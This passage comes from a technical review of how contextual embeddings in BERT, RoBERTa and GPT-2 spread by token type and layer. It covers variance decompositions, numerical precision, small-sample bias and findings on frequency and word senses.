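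This comparison used only ten sentences, which form 45 pairs, and one small model with 130 million parameters. The contrast also depended on the text. On the 1,500 sentence pairs of STS-B, the averaged outputs had an average cosine of 0.9966, close to the 0.9992 of the final states. STS-B pairs are matched rather than random, which may raise the figure, but the average cosine for the same readout still went from 0.453 on the ten sentences to 0.9966 on STS-B. A published average cosine therefore means little unless the paper also reports the readout, the text and how the pairs were chosen.

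A set of vectors with a value near 1 can still be useful. Wagh and Singh trained classifiers on the final states. The classifier that judged whether sentences are grammatical gave all 1,043 sentences the same answer, which they attribute to the nearly constant input. But the classifier that judged whether film reviews are positive or negative reached 79.0% accuracy, not far below the 84.4% achieved with the averaged outputs. The small differences between the vectors must therefore have carried information about sentiment.

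### Computing everything in one pass

Storing all the embeddings is impractical. For one layer of the smaller BERT model, 12.4 million vectors of 768 numbers take about 38 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and there are 13 layers. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira instead process the embedding of one occurrence at a time and discard it. For each token type, they keep a count k, an average vector m and a mean squared norm q. Together with M and V, these take about 74 megabytes per layer.

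When a new embedding x of that type arrives, the update is

1. new k = k + 1
2. new m = m + (x − m)/(new k)
3. new q = q + (‖x‖² − q)/(new k)

At any point, M(X_t) = ‖m‖² and V(X_t) = q − ‖m‖². In the four-vector example, the first vector of type a is (4, 1), which gives k = 1, m = (4, 1) and q = 17, so M = 17 and V = 0. Adding (4, −1) gives k = 2, m = (4, 0) and q = 17, so M = 16 and V = 1.

Once the text is finished, the values for the types combine into values for the whole layer. With n as the sum of all the counts and p_t = n_t/n,

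m = Σ p_t m_t

Q = Σ p_t Q(X_t)

V_W = Σ p_t V(X_t)

Then M = ‖m‖², V = Q − M and V_B = V − V_W. For types a and b, these formulas give the same values as before. Weighting all types equally changes only p_t in the last step, so one pass through the text is enough to compare the two weightings.

### When Q − M loses precision

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format. If M is nearly as large as Q, their leading digits cancel in the subtraction, and most of what remains is rounding error.

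Moving the four example vectors 10,000 units to the right leaves V at 2 but changes Q to 100,060,011 and M to 100,060,009. Near 100 million, the 32-bit floating-point format can represent only multiples of 8, so Q and M both round to 100,060,008 and the computed V is 0.

In *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance* (1983), Chan, Golub and Leveque analysed the problem for ordinary numbers and found that the possible relative error of the subtraction grows in proportion to Q/V, in the present notation. A mean share of 0.9999 means that Q/V is 10,000, so the subtraction can lose about four digits, in addition to the errors that build up over a long sum. The computed variance can be negative, which they call "a blessing in disguise" because it alerts the programmer.

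A variance that is wrong but still positive is harder to notice. *BETULA* (2020) describes the same fault in BIRCH, a clustering method, and notes that it usually makes the variance too small. This would make a layer's embeddings look less spread out than they are. The paper adds that centring all the data once may not be enough, because a tight cluster can still lie far from the new origin. The embeddings of a token type with a small V(X_t) form such a cluster.

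One remedy is to avoid the subtraction. Welford's method, from 1962, keeps a running sum s of squared distances from the average in place of q. When x arrives,

new s = s + (x − old m)·(x − new m)

and V(X_t) = s/k. The added term is never negative, so large numbers never have to cancel. For type a, the second vector differs from the old average by (0, −2) and from the new one by (0, −1). Their dot product is 2, so s = 2 and V = 1.

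Two sets A and B also combine without subtracting large squares. The rule, which Chan, Golub and LeVeque (1979), in *Updating Formulae and a Pairwise Algorithm for Computing Sample Variances*, derived and *Power Transform Revisited* (2025) restates for current use, becomes for vectors

s_AB = s_A + s_B + (n_A n_B/(n_A + n_B)) ‖m_B − m_A‖²

For types a and b, this is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by 4 gives V = 2. If A and B are token types, the first two terms are the variation within types and the last is the variation between them. Merging all the types one at a time and adding up the last terms gives n V_B directly.

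The 1979 report includes a test that corresponds to a mean share of 0.9999. With 1,024 random numbers in single precision, the subtraction gave no correct digits on average, a running update like Welford's gave 3.6, and computing the average and then the squared distances in a second pass gave 4.4.

The simplest remedy is to keep the running values in 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits. The plain subtraction is then more than accurate enough, even at a mean share of 0.9999. In the 64-bit tests of *Extending Sheldon M. Ross's Method for Efficient Large-Scale Variance Computation* (2024), two-pass computation and merging stayed accurate for data with a variance of 1 and an average of up to a billion. Welford's method lost accuracy at smaller averages, but the embeddings discussed here have averages far below a billion times their standard deviation.

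Researchers have to specify the higher precision because NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, averages 32-bit numbers in 32-bit arithmetic by default. In an example from its documentation, the average of an equal number of 1s and 0.1s comes out as 0.54999924 instead of 0.55. The danger is small for BERT, because Q is only about two to six times V for the token types that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list, but it grows in layers where the mean share approaches 1.

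### Small samples make M too large

Even without rounding error, M is too large on average when it is computed from a sample. A single vector is its own average, so we can't use it to measure how much a type varies. Every type that occurs only once therefore has M = Q and V = 0, as type a did after its first occurrence, when M was 17.

To find the size of the error, suppose that a type has a true average μ and a true total variance V₀ over all the contexts in which it might occur, and that the text supplies n independent occurrences. Write each as x_i = μ + e_i, where the deviations e_i average zero. The measured average is μ plus the average deviation ē, so

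M = ‖μ‖² + 2 μ·ē + ‖ē‖²

Over many possible samples, the middle term averages to zero. The last term equals (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j e_i·e_j. The products with i ≠ j average to zero because the occurrences are independent, and the n products with i = j average V₀ each. The last term therefore averages nV₀/n² = V₀/n, so the measured M exceeds the true value ‖μ‖² by V₀/n on average.

Q has no such error, so the measured V must be too small by the same amount, and its average is V₀(n − 1)/n. This means that V/(n − 1) estimates the excess V₀/n from the measured values alone:

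corrected M = M − V/(n − 1)

corrected V = V + V/(n − 1)

The corrected M is the average dot product over distinct pairs. For type a it is 16 − 1/1 = 15, which is the dot product of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Ethayarajh's self-similarity also averages over distinct pairs, so it avoids this bias. A type with one occurrence can't be corrected, because the correction would be 0/0.

The token "wisconsin" occurs 10 times in Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's BERT data, with M = 401.6 and V = 87.1 at layer 6. The correction is 87.1/9, or 9.7, which lowers M to 391.9 and raises V to 96.8. The table applies the same formula to three other types from their list.

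| Type | Occurrences | M | Corrected M | V | Corrected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 94,718 | 273.9 | 273.9 | 167.1 | 167.1 |
| hedge | 59 | 333.5 | 330.6 | 165.9 | 168.8 |
| retail | 10 | 344.5 | 329.2 | 137.6 | 152.9 |
| wisconsin | 10 | 401.6 | 391.9 | 87.1 | 96.8 |

This bias can make M appear to depend on rarity when it does not. If every type had a true squared mean norm of 300 and a true variance of 180, the measured M would average 480 for types seen once, 390 for types seen twice, 318 for types seen ten times and 300.2 for types seen a thousand times. Measured M would fall with frequency, and measured V would rise. The word-averaging artefact has the opposite effect on M for rare words, lowering it, so a study that averages tokens into words and includes very rare ones would contain both errors.

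Yamagiwa and Shimodaira report that rarer types have a larger M, and they avoid most of this bias by excluding types with fewer than ten occurrences. The M of "Wisconsin" exceeds that of "his" by 127.7 before correction and 118.0 after it, so the bias explains less than a tenth of the difference.

### Why V_B needs repeated occurrences

A random sample of 1,000 embeddings is often enough to estimate the average vector of a whole layer, because the bias in M is only V/999. The same sample cannot give a usable estimate of V_B, which depends on the average of each type. Many types occur only once in the sample, so their measured variance is zero and all their variation from context to context is counted in V_B.

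Suppose that every type has the same true variance V₀. The measured variance of a type with n_t occurrences is too low by V₀/n_t on average. The type has weight n_t/n in V_W, so it lowers V_W by V₀/n. With K types in the sample, the measured V_W is therefore too low by the fraction K/n, and nearly all of the missing variance is added to V_B. In the BERT data, K/n is 24,149 divided by 12.4 million, or 0.2%. If 1,000 random embeddings contained 400 types, K/n would be 40%, and true values of V_W = 150 and V_B = 30 would both be measured as about 90.

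A correction would have to rely on the types that occur at least twice, which are mostly common words, and their variance may not be typical. With limited resources, it is better to choose the types first, collect a few dozen occurrences of each, and weight each type by its frequency in the full text.

### Error bars from whole documents

The formulas for bias assume independent occurrences, but tokens from the same document share a topic and an author, and the same names often recur. If a character's name occurs sixty times in one novel and nowhere else in the corpus, a researcher can learn how it is used in that novel but little about how it is used in general.

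The effect on a whole layer can be large. Suppose each document supplies b tokens, and let ρ be the average dot product between the deviations of two tokens from the same document, divided by V₀. The average squared error of the mean vector is then

(V₀/n) × (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 documents of 200 tokens each and ρ = 0.05, the factor in brackets is 10.95. The 200,000 tokens fix the average vector only as well as about 18,000 independent ones would. The bias in M grows by the same factor. To remove it, a researcher can average dot products only over pairs from different documents. If s_d is the sum of the n_d embeddings in document d, that average is

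(‖Σ s_d‖² − Σ ‖s_d‖²)/(n² − Σ n_d²)

Error bars should therefore come from resampling documents instead of tokens. A researcher with 1,000 documents draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the statistics. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Only the spread is useful, because the repeated documents raise M again in every resample.

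Resampling requires running the model only once, because the merging formula can combine stored counts, averages and sums of squares for each document. V_W and V_B need these values for every type in every document. Storing them for, say, 100 groups of documents and resampling the groups takes less space. If the sample consists of single sentences, as in Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's data, the unit to resample is the book each sentence came from. The resulting error bars show how much the values might vary if other books had been drawn from the same collection. Measuring how much they would change on news or code requires a second corpus.

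## Reading the statistics for a single token

Each token type has its own M and V, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list them for 34 types in layer 6 of the smaller BERT model. They drew the types at random from ten frequency bands, so that the list runs from very common words to rare ones. These are nine of them:

| Type | Occurrences | Q | M | V | M/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| had | 56,623 | 454.8 | 245.7 | 209.1 | 0.54 |
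| because | 8,484 | 471.2 | 334.7 | 136.5 | 0.71 |
| once | 5,022 | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 | 0.49 |
| jeans | 727 | 500.3 | 406.6 | 93.7 | 0.81 |
| winked | 229 | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 | 0.83 |
| passes | 118 | 490.9 | 266.6 | 224.3 | 0.54 |
| elli | 61 | 501.3 | 275.2 | 226.1 | 0.55 |
| ironically | 33 | 483.0 | 388.2 | 94.8 | 0.80 |
| anarchy | 12 | 484.7 | 391.3 | 93.4 | 0.81 |

The embeddings of "once" and "winked" have almost the same average squared length. The squared length of the average vector makes up 83% of this for "winked" but only 49% for "once", and the rest is variance. Because BERT's embeddings are all of similar length, these shares are also close to the average cosine between two occurrences of the word. Two embeddings of "winked" therefore point in much the same direction, while two embeddings of "once" are often about 60 degrees apart.

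Yamagiwa and Shimodaira plotted V against M for the token types in a smaller and a larger version of each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and fitted a straight line to those within their frequency limits. In the middle layer of the larger RoBERTa model, the line has a slope of −1.008 and accounts for 99.9% of the variation in V (R² = 0.999). The middle layers of the other BERT and RoBERTa models come close to these values. In GPT-2, the slope gets no steeper than about −0.2 and R² no higher than about 0.5. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira call the pattern a strong trade-off between the norm of the average and the variance.

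### What the slope measures

Some of this trade-off is arithmetic. V is equal to Q − M, so any increase in M lowers V unless Q rises too. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. With both computed over token types,

cov(V, M) = cov(Q, M) − var(M)

slope = −1 + cov(Q, M)/var(M)

The slope is therefore −1 whenever Q and M are uncorrelated, even if Q varies a lot. R² is more informative. When Q and M are uncorrelated, it equals var(M)/(var(M) + var(Q)), which is close to 1 only if Q varies much less than M. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's finding therefore means that Q, the average squared length, is nearly the same for all token types in the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa.

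Q is steady across the 34 listed types, with a standard deviation of 13, compared with 49 for M and 48 for V. A line fitted to these types alone has a slope of −0.95 and an R² of 0.93. For the larger RoBERTa model, the published slope and R² imply that the standard deviation of Q is about 3% of that of M.

In GPT-2, by contrast, a slope of −0.2 means that cov(Q, M)/var(M) is 0.8, so if one type's M is 100 units above another's, its Q is on average 80 units higher and its V only 20 units lower. So a large M in GPT-2 comes mostly from longer embeddings and only a little from closer agreement in their direction.

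Scaling every GPT-2 embedding to length 1 would not make the test fairer, because Q would then be 1 for every type and the points would lie exactly on a line with slope −1. Q is already nearly constant across types in BERT and RoBERTa, so once we know a type's M, its V adds very little. In GPT-2, M and V measure two separate properties of a type, and a researcher should report the mean share M/Q alongside them.

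### Why Q is nearly constant in BERT and RoBERTa

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira attribute the steady Q to layer normalization. In these Post-LN models, every embedding at the end of a layer has the form x = γz + β, multiplied coordinate by coordinate, where z is a normalized vector with squared length d. The squared length of the embedding is

‖x‖² = Σ γ_i² z_i² + 2 Σ γ_i β_i z_i + Σ β_i²

with sums over the d coordinates. The last term is the same for every embedding in the layer. The first would be too if all the γ_i were equal, since the z_i² always add up to d. It varies only to the extent that some vectors put more of their length into coordinates with a large γ. The middle term varies with how z lines up with the products γ_i β_i. If the γ_i are fairly even and the middle term is small, Q has little room to vary.

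M and V can still differ between types. For example, when every γ_i is 1 and β is zero, (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are two possible normalized vectors in four dimensions. A type whose occurrences all have the first vector has M = 4 and V = 0. If half of its occurrences have each vector, their average is (1, 0, 0, −1), so M = 2 and V = 2. Q is 4 in both cases, and any other mixture of the two vectors also lies on the line M + V = 4, which has slope −1.

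In an appendix, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira also try to prove that Q is nearly constant. They assume that, for any given token type, all the coordinates of z follow the same distribution. Because the elements of each z sum to zero and their squares average 1, every coordinate must then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the occurrences of that type. The middle term averages out, leaving

Q(X_t) ≈ Σ γ_i² + Σ β_i²

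for every type, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_t.

The assumption that every coordinate of z averages zero for every type is too strong. It implies that every type, including "once" and "winked", has the same average embedding, β. All types would then have the same M, equal to Σ β_i², and the same V, equal to Σ γ_i², apart from sampling error, and the variance between types, V_B, would be zero. But M ranges from 239.9 to 406.6 across the listed BERT types. The proof makes Q constant by assuming away the differences in M and V that it was meant to help explain. The simpler argument from the fixed length of z avoids this problem, but it shows only that Q is limited. How much Q varies in practice depends on the γ and β that each model has learned.

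Yamagiwa and Shimodaira describe the proof's assumption as an ideal scenario that need not reflect reality, and they say the resulting formulas have "only limited value". They also don't establish why Q varies least in the middle layers. Normalization can't be the whole reason, since a Post-LN model normalizes the output of every layer, including the last. They hypothesize that the middle layers are less affected by the special roles of the input layer, which holds the stored embeddings, and the output layer, which prepares the prediction.

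They also suggest that the constraint on length in BERT may reflect something real about language, because GPT-2 shows a similar trade-off without any direct constraint on length. This is weak support, because the slope for GPT-2 shows that Q rises with M instead of staying constant.

Q may not be constant in current models either. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models the first token of a prompt has its own distribution of lengths. Lengths vary much more across all the tokens of a prompt than across last tokens alone, because different positions have different typical lengths. A type that often starts a text could therefore have an unusual Q because of where it occurs, regardless of its meaning.

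### M as strength of meaning

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira read a large M as a sign that a token carries a lot of meaning. "Once" has a small M, and they point out that it is on a standard list of stopwords, common words with little content. They take the link between length and meaning from *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, in which Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2023) studied static embeddings from the algorithm behind word2vec.

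Oyama and colleagues measured how informative a word w is by comparing two distributions: how often each word w′ appears near w, written p(w′|w), and how often it appears in the text overall, p(w′). The Kullback-Leibler divergence sums up the difference:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log(p(w′|w)/p(w′))

This measure is near zero for a word that can appear next to almost anything. In a text of 17 million words, Oyama and colleagues found a value of 0.04 for "the" and 10.24 for "stenella", a genus of dolphins. Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences, the squared length of the embedding followed the measure closely, with an R² of 0.83.

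Both quantities are inflated for rare words because the text is finite, and Oyama and colleagues corrected for this. After the correction, squared length was better at telling proper nouns from verbs, with its score rising from 0.656 to 0.842 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). So for these static embeddings, length carries information about meaning beyond frequency.

In the theory of Oyama and colleagues, 2 KL(w) is approximately the squared length of the word's vector after centring and a further linear transformation, similar to whitening, that rescales the directions of the space. M(X_t) is measured from the origin, so it also includes the offset that all tokens share. In the four-vector example, type a has an M of 16 and type b an M of 4, but both averages are 1 away from the overall average (3, 0). The closest counterpart to the squared length in the theory is therefore ‖m_t − m‖², the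 type's contribution to V_B before weighting.

The evidence for contextual embeddings is also weaker. Oyama and colleagues extended the theory to the last layer of language models, where KL compares the model's predictions at one position with its typical predictions. They tested this on 2,000 sentences and obtained these values of R²:

| Model | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
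| BERT | 0.183 | 0.003 |
| RoBERTa | 0.557 | 0.196 |
| GPT-2 | 0.054 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 | 0.112 | 0.127 |

They conclude that an approximate linear relationship appears to hold overall. But the theory requires whitened vectors, and whitening weakened the fit for BERT and RoBERTa, the two families with the strongest trade-off between M and V. For BERT, it removed the relationship almost completely.

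Yokoi and colleagues argue, however, that the link between length and information depends on how a model was trained. In their account, word2vec's training gives informative words longer vectors, while the softmax cross-entropy loss common in language models gives longer vectors to uninformative words such as "the". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) notes that layer normalization gives all token embeddings nearly the same length. A quantity computed from the normalized embeddings for one attention head still had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency. The paper suggests that a model may store something like information gain in places other than the length.

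Another, simpler objection is that the results of Oyama and colleagues concern the length of individual vectors. The average squared length of a type's vectors is Q, which barely differs between types in BERT. M differs because vectors that point in different directions have a shorter average. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira write that tokens with weaker meanings have larger variance, but with Q nearly fixed, a small M and a large V are the same observation. To show that M measures strength of meaning, a researcher would have to compare it with an outside measure of meaning, such as KL(w) or human ratings.

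The two ideas could still be connected. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) found that rarer words and words with more specific meanings generally carry more information in Llama 3.2-1B. The paper hypothesizes that common, vague words need to get more information from their context. If so, the embeddings of a word with little content of its own would depend mostly on its neighbours, which would give the word a small M and a large V.

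### Frequent tokens spread more widely

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that M falls and V rises as token types become more frequent, in nearly all layers of all six models. Q hardly changes with frequency in layer 6 of the smaller BERT model, but in GPT-2 the slope of Q against frequency increases with depth.

Among the 34 listed types, each tenfold increase in frequency lowers M by about 28 on average and raises V by about 23. Correcting for small-sample bias reduces both figures by about 2. Frequency accounts for 42% of the variation in M and 28% in V, so most of the difference between types has other causes.

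"Because" is one of the clearest exceptions to the trend in this list, which predicts a V of about 191 for a word with 8,484 occurrences. Its actual V is 136.5, lower than that of "hedge", which occurs 59 times. The likely explanation is that "because" has one use, introducing a reason, while "once", which is equally a function word, can mean "one time", "formerly" or "as soon as". "Because" also has a larger M than "hunter" or "jewel", which is evidence against reading M as strength of meaning.

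"Elli" departs from the trend in the other direction. The trend predicts a V of about 142 for a token that occurs only 61 times, but the V of "Elli" is 226.1. "Elli" isn't an English word, and most of its occurrences are probably pieces of longer names, so the large V may reflect the variety of words that contain these letters. "Jeans" has the largest M in the list despite being fairly common, perhaps because novels mention jeans mostly as something a character is wearing.

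A study with a different design supports the general trend. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words from Wikipedia. They then computed the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses each word's ten BERT embeddings. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency in BERT's training data. Because every word had ten occurrences, the trend can't come from common words having larger samples. The result also held when they measured spread by the distances between pairs of embeddings.

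Bernas and colleagues report that the input embeddings of frequent tokens move less between checkpoints during training. This looks like the opposite result, but they did not measure how a token's contextual embeddings differ between sentences.

### Several senses or varied contexts

Frequent words also tend to have more senses, which could explain their larger V. But a word with a single sense can appear in many kinds of sentence, and each may change its embedding, so a large V doesn't necessarily mean that a word has many senses.

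The variance within a type splits by sense just as the total variance splits by type. Suppose a word has two senses, which make up shares p and 1 − p of its occurrences, and the average vectors of the two senses are a distance D apart. Then

V(X_t) = average variance within a sense + p(1 − p)D²

An even split between the senses adds 0.25D² to V, but a 99-to-1 split adds only 0.0099D², about 25 times less. V therefore depends on how often people use each sense, while a dictionary counts both equally. This means a weak correlation between V and the number of senses in a dictionary does not show that senses are unimportant.

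Ethayarajh found that stopwords such as "the", "of" and "to" have among the lowest self-similarity in every layer of the models he studied, although they have few distinct senses. He concluded that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation in its embeddings, and that models do not simply choose from a fixed list of senses.

Zhou and colleagues tried to separate the effect of frequency from that of the number of senses a word has in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. Frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in the radius, the number of senses alone 45%, and the two together 58%. Frequency adds 13 percentage points to what senses explain, and senses add 10 points to what frequency explains. The remaining 35 points could be due to either, because the two are closely related. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) also finds that English words with one sense are much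 less frequent than words with several. Part of speech differs as well, since only 10.8% of the single-sense words are verbs.

More direct evidence comes from pairs of sentences in which experts judged that a word has the same meaning. If only a change of sense moved the embeddings apart, frequency should not matter for these pairs. Zhou and colleagues found that the cosine between the two embeddings still fell as frequency rose, although frequency explained only 13% of its variation. This effect can cause errors when cosine is used to decide whether two uses have the same meaning. With a threshold of about 0.8, they classified 25% of the pairs for the most frequent words as having the same meaning, while human judges classified 54% that way.

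In *Lost in Context?*, Wang and Zhang (2022) measured how much the embeddings of a single word sense vary. These embeddings can be highly consistent, but the variation depends on the word's part of speech, its number of senses and the length of the sentence. The first words of different sentences also tend to have more similar embeddings, so some of a type's V can come from where it appears in a sentence rather than from its meaning.

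#### Contextual diversity and Zipf's law of meaning

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf proposed in 1945 that the number of a word's meanings grows as a power of its frequency. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *A New Formulation of Zipf's Meaning-Frequency Law through Contextual Diversity*, replaced the number of meanings with a measure of how widely a word's embeddings spread. With l as the mean resultant length of a word's embeddings and d as the number of dimensions, their contextual diversity is

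v = (1 − l²)/(l(d − l²))

For vectors of length 1, l² equals M, so v contains the same information as M. If we treat BERT's embeddings as equal in length, v is about 0.00096 for "once" and 0.00024 for "winked".

Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii ranked words by frequency, averaged v over groups of 100 words, and found that the average rises as a power of frequency in English and Japanese texts and in Bible translations in 24 languages. With the larger BERT model and recent American texts, the exponent is 0.056, so a tenfold increase in frequency raises the average by only about 14%. Averaging over 100 words hides exceptions such as "because".

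They ran two controls that help interpret the trend. When they shuffled the words of the corpus, each word kept its frequency but lost its normal contexts, and the power law disappeared, so frequency alone is not enough to produce the trend. When they replaced the embeddings with random unit vectors, v followed a power law almost perfectly, with an exponent of 0.5. They take this as a sign that real words use only a small part of the available space, but small-sample bias explains the exponent. The average of n random unit vectors has length about 1/√n, which makes v about √n/d. This bias is minor for the real words because they all occur more than 100 times and have averages far from zero.

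Contextual diversity correlated with the number of senses in WordNet at 0.47 for the smaller BERT model and 0.42 for the larger one, so the number of senses accounts for about a fifth of the variation in contextual diversity. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* gives examples from a newer model, ModernBERT. "Colitis" and "debtor" each have one sense, with v values of 0.00010 and 0.00012, well below the 0.00072 of "mark", which has 30 senses. But "triple" has a higher v than "mark", 0.00081, with only 7 senses.

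Spelling mistakes also raise v. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii found that v was higher in texts by learners of English than in the same texts after native speakers had corrected them, at almost every frequency. A learner who writes "form" instead of "from" gives the token "form" an extra use as a preposition. V and v are therefore best read as measures of how varied a token's uses are in a particular text. That variety comes from different senses, varied contexts, errors and, for tokens such as "elli", the different words that contain the token.

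The two papers still disagree about medium-sized GPT-2. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found that V rises with frequency, while Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii found a weak tendency for v to fall. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii did find a rise in the much larger GPT-2 XL, and they suggest that GPT-2 needs to be larger than BERT to separate meanings because it sees only the words before a token. But the two papers used different texts and frequency ranges, and only Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii removed differences in length. A fair comparison would compute both measures from the same embeddings.

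#### Testing whether one token spreads more than another

A common way to test whether two tokens differ in spread by more than chance would produce is to pool their embeddings, split them at random into two new groups many times, and count how often the random groups differ in spread at least as much as the real ones. This test is unreliable if the tokens have different averages. Each random group contains embeddings of both tokens, so its spread includes the distance between their averages as well as the variation within each token.

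*Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* corrects this by first reflecting one set of embeddings so that both averages point in the same direction. The reflection preserves the distances within that set, and therefore its spread. The paper tested 300 pairs of words that were ten places apart in a ranking by spread, and counted any significant difference as a false alarm. The reflection reduced false alarms from 4.0% to 2.7% (12 pairs to 8), but these counts are too small to establish the size of the benefit. The test also summarises each token by the length of its average vector, so it can't distinguish a token with two tight clusters of uses from one whose uses are spread evenly.

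## How the statistics change across layers and models

The values for "once" and "winked" come from one layer of one model. To see how a whole set of embeddings changes across layers, researchers measure it at every layer, usually with the average cosine and less often with M and V.

### The first layer-by-layer measurements

In 2019 Ethayarajh compared BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. At each layer he drew 1,000 random word occurrences and averaged the cosines between their vectors. The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector depends only on its spelling. In GPT-2 it stayed at about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and then rose steeply, until in layer 12 almost any two words had a cosine near 1. The average also tended to be higher in the upper layers of BERT and ELMo, though it was much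 lower in BERT's last layer than in the one before it.

Adjusted self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's occurrences minus the average cosine between random words. It was lower in the upper layers of all three models, meaning that a word's occurrences became less alike with depth relative to random words. In GPT-2's last layer it was almost zero, and Ethayarajh concluded that this layer's embeddings are almost completely specific to their context.

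This conclusion has a problem, because no cosine can exceed 1. Once random words have an average cosine of 0.99, no word can have an adjusted self-similarity above 0.01, however little its context affects it. A measure without this ceiling divides by the room that is left. For a large set of vectors of length 1, with types weighted by frequency,

(average self-similarity − average cosine)/(1 − average cosine) = V_B/V

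because the numerator is V_B and the denominator is 1 − M, which is V. If random words average 0.99 and occurrences of the same word average 0.995, the adjusted self-similarity is only 0.005. But V_B/V is 0.5, so half of the variance still lies between token types.

Ethayarajh also measured how similar the words in a sentence are. He averaged the embeddings in the sentence, took the cosine between each word's embedding and that average, and subtracted the average cosine of random pairs. In BERT the result was above 0.20 in all but one layer, which he took as a sign that words in the same sentence are more similar to each other than random words are. In GPT-2 the result was close to zero in most layers.

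The baseline is too low for this comparison, since a vector is usually closer to an average that includes it than to another single vector. If n vectors of length 1 all have a cosine of c with one another, each has a cosine with their average of

√((1 + (n − 1)c)/n)

For a sentence of 15 words with c = 0.4, the formula gives 0.66. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.26, even if the words are no more alike than random ones. BERT's values above 0.20 are therefore weak evidence that words in the same sentence are more alike than random words. GPT-2's values are lower than the formula predicts, possibly because a very long vector at the first position dominates the sentence average.

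### What "less than 5%" refers to

According to Ethayarajh's abstract, a static embedding can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual embeddings, on average. This figure is based on the top-component share, p1. For a matrix whose rows are the n embeddings of a token type, p1 is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, which equals nQ. The largest squared singular value is the sum of the embeddings' squared projections onto the direction that fits them best. Ethayarajh's formula does not centre the matrix, so p1 is a share of the embeddings' total squared length, including the part due to their average vector.

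An uncentred p1 can't be smaller than the type's mean share. To see why, let u be the unit vector in the direction of the type's average. The average of (u·x)² over the occurrences is at least the square of the average of u·x, and that square is M(X_t). The best-fitting direction does at least as well as u, so

p1(X_t) ≥ M(X_t)/Q(X_t)

For the 34 BERT types that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira list, the right-hand side ranges from 0.49 to 0.83, so a single direction accounts for at least about half of the squared length of each. The average vector also dominates the uncentred matrix in Qwen3-0.6B, a much newer model. Cao and colleagues found that it aligns more closely with the top singular direction than with any other.

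The figure of less than 5% is calculated by subtracting a baseline, the uncentred p1 of randomly chosen words, which is large when all the embeddings share an offset. In the four-vector example, p1 is 0.94 for type a, 0.80 for type b and 0.91 for all four vectors together. The adjusted values are therefore 0.03 and −0.11, although one direction accounts for at least 80% of the squared length of each type. The adjusted value measures how much better one direction fits a word's embeddings than it fits a random mixture of words, so it can be small even when a fixed vector fits the word well.

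Ethayarajh also reports the raw shares, which are hard to explain. They average below 5% in every layer of ELMo and BERT, and about 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. The printed formula cannot give such low values for BERT if BERT's mean shares are anywhere near those above. Small samples also make low averages hard to obtain, because a matrix with n rows has at most n non-zero singular values, so the largest accounts for at least 1/n of the total. For a word with five occurrences, the minimum number in the study, that is 20%. The raw figures probably come from another calculation, which makes the adjusted figure uncertain too.

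Ethayarajh's own benchmark results suggest that one fixed vector per word can be quite useful. He used each word's best-fitting direction as a static embedding and tested it on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.315, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, which are both static methods. Vectors from BERT's last layer scored 0.233, and those from GPT-2 did worse than GloVe in every layer he listed.

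### Where the growing mean share comes from

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira split Q into M, V_W and V_B at every layer of their six models. They published the layer values only as plots, but the trends are clear. The mean share M/Q generally rises with depth, and V/Q falls by the same amount because the two add up to 1. The share V_W/V also rises with depth, in all six models.

V_W also rises as a fraction of Q. Since V/Q falls, V_B/Q must fall by more than V_W/Q rises. So the differences between token types shrink relative to both the average vector and the variation within types. A deeper embedding depends less on its token type and more on its context and on what all embeddings share. This supports Ethayarajh's view that deeper layers are more specific to context. The rise in V_W/V is better evidence for this view than the adjusted self-similarity, because the upper limit of V_W/V does not fall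 as the average cosine rises.

In GPT-2, V/Q falls with depth, but the raw V grows until the last layer, where it drops, perhaps only because of the final normalization. Similarly, the variance between types, V_B, grows while V_B/V falls. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira summarise their results by writing that V and V_B decrease with depth, but for GPT-2 this is true only of the normalized values.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that in a 46-layer version of Google's Gemma, the average length of residual-stream vectors grows from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. Squared lengths therefore grow about 2,000-fold, so comparing raw M or V between those layers would mostly measure this growth. The average length doesn't rise at every layer, and it drops from 29,200 to 25,100 between layers 42 and 43.

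### Speech, images and a correlation test

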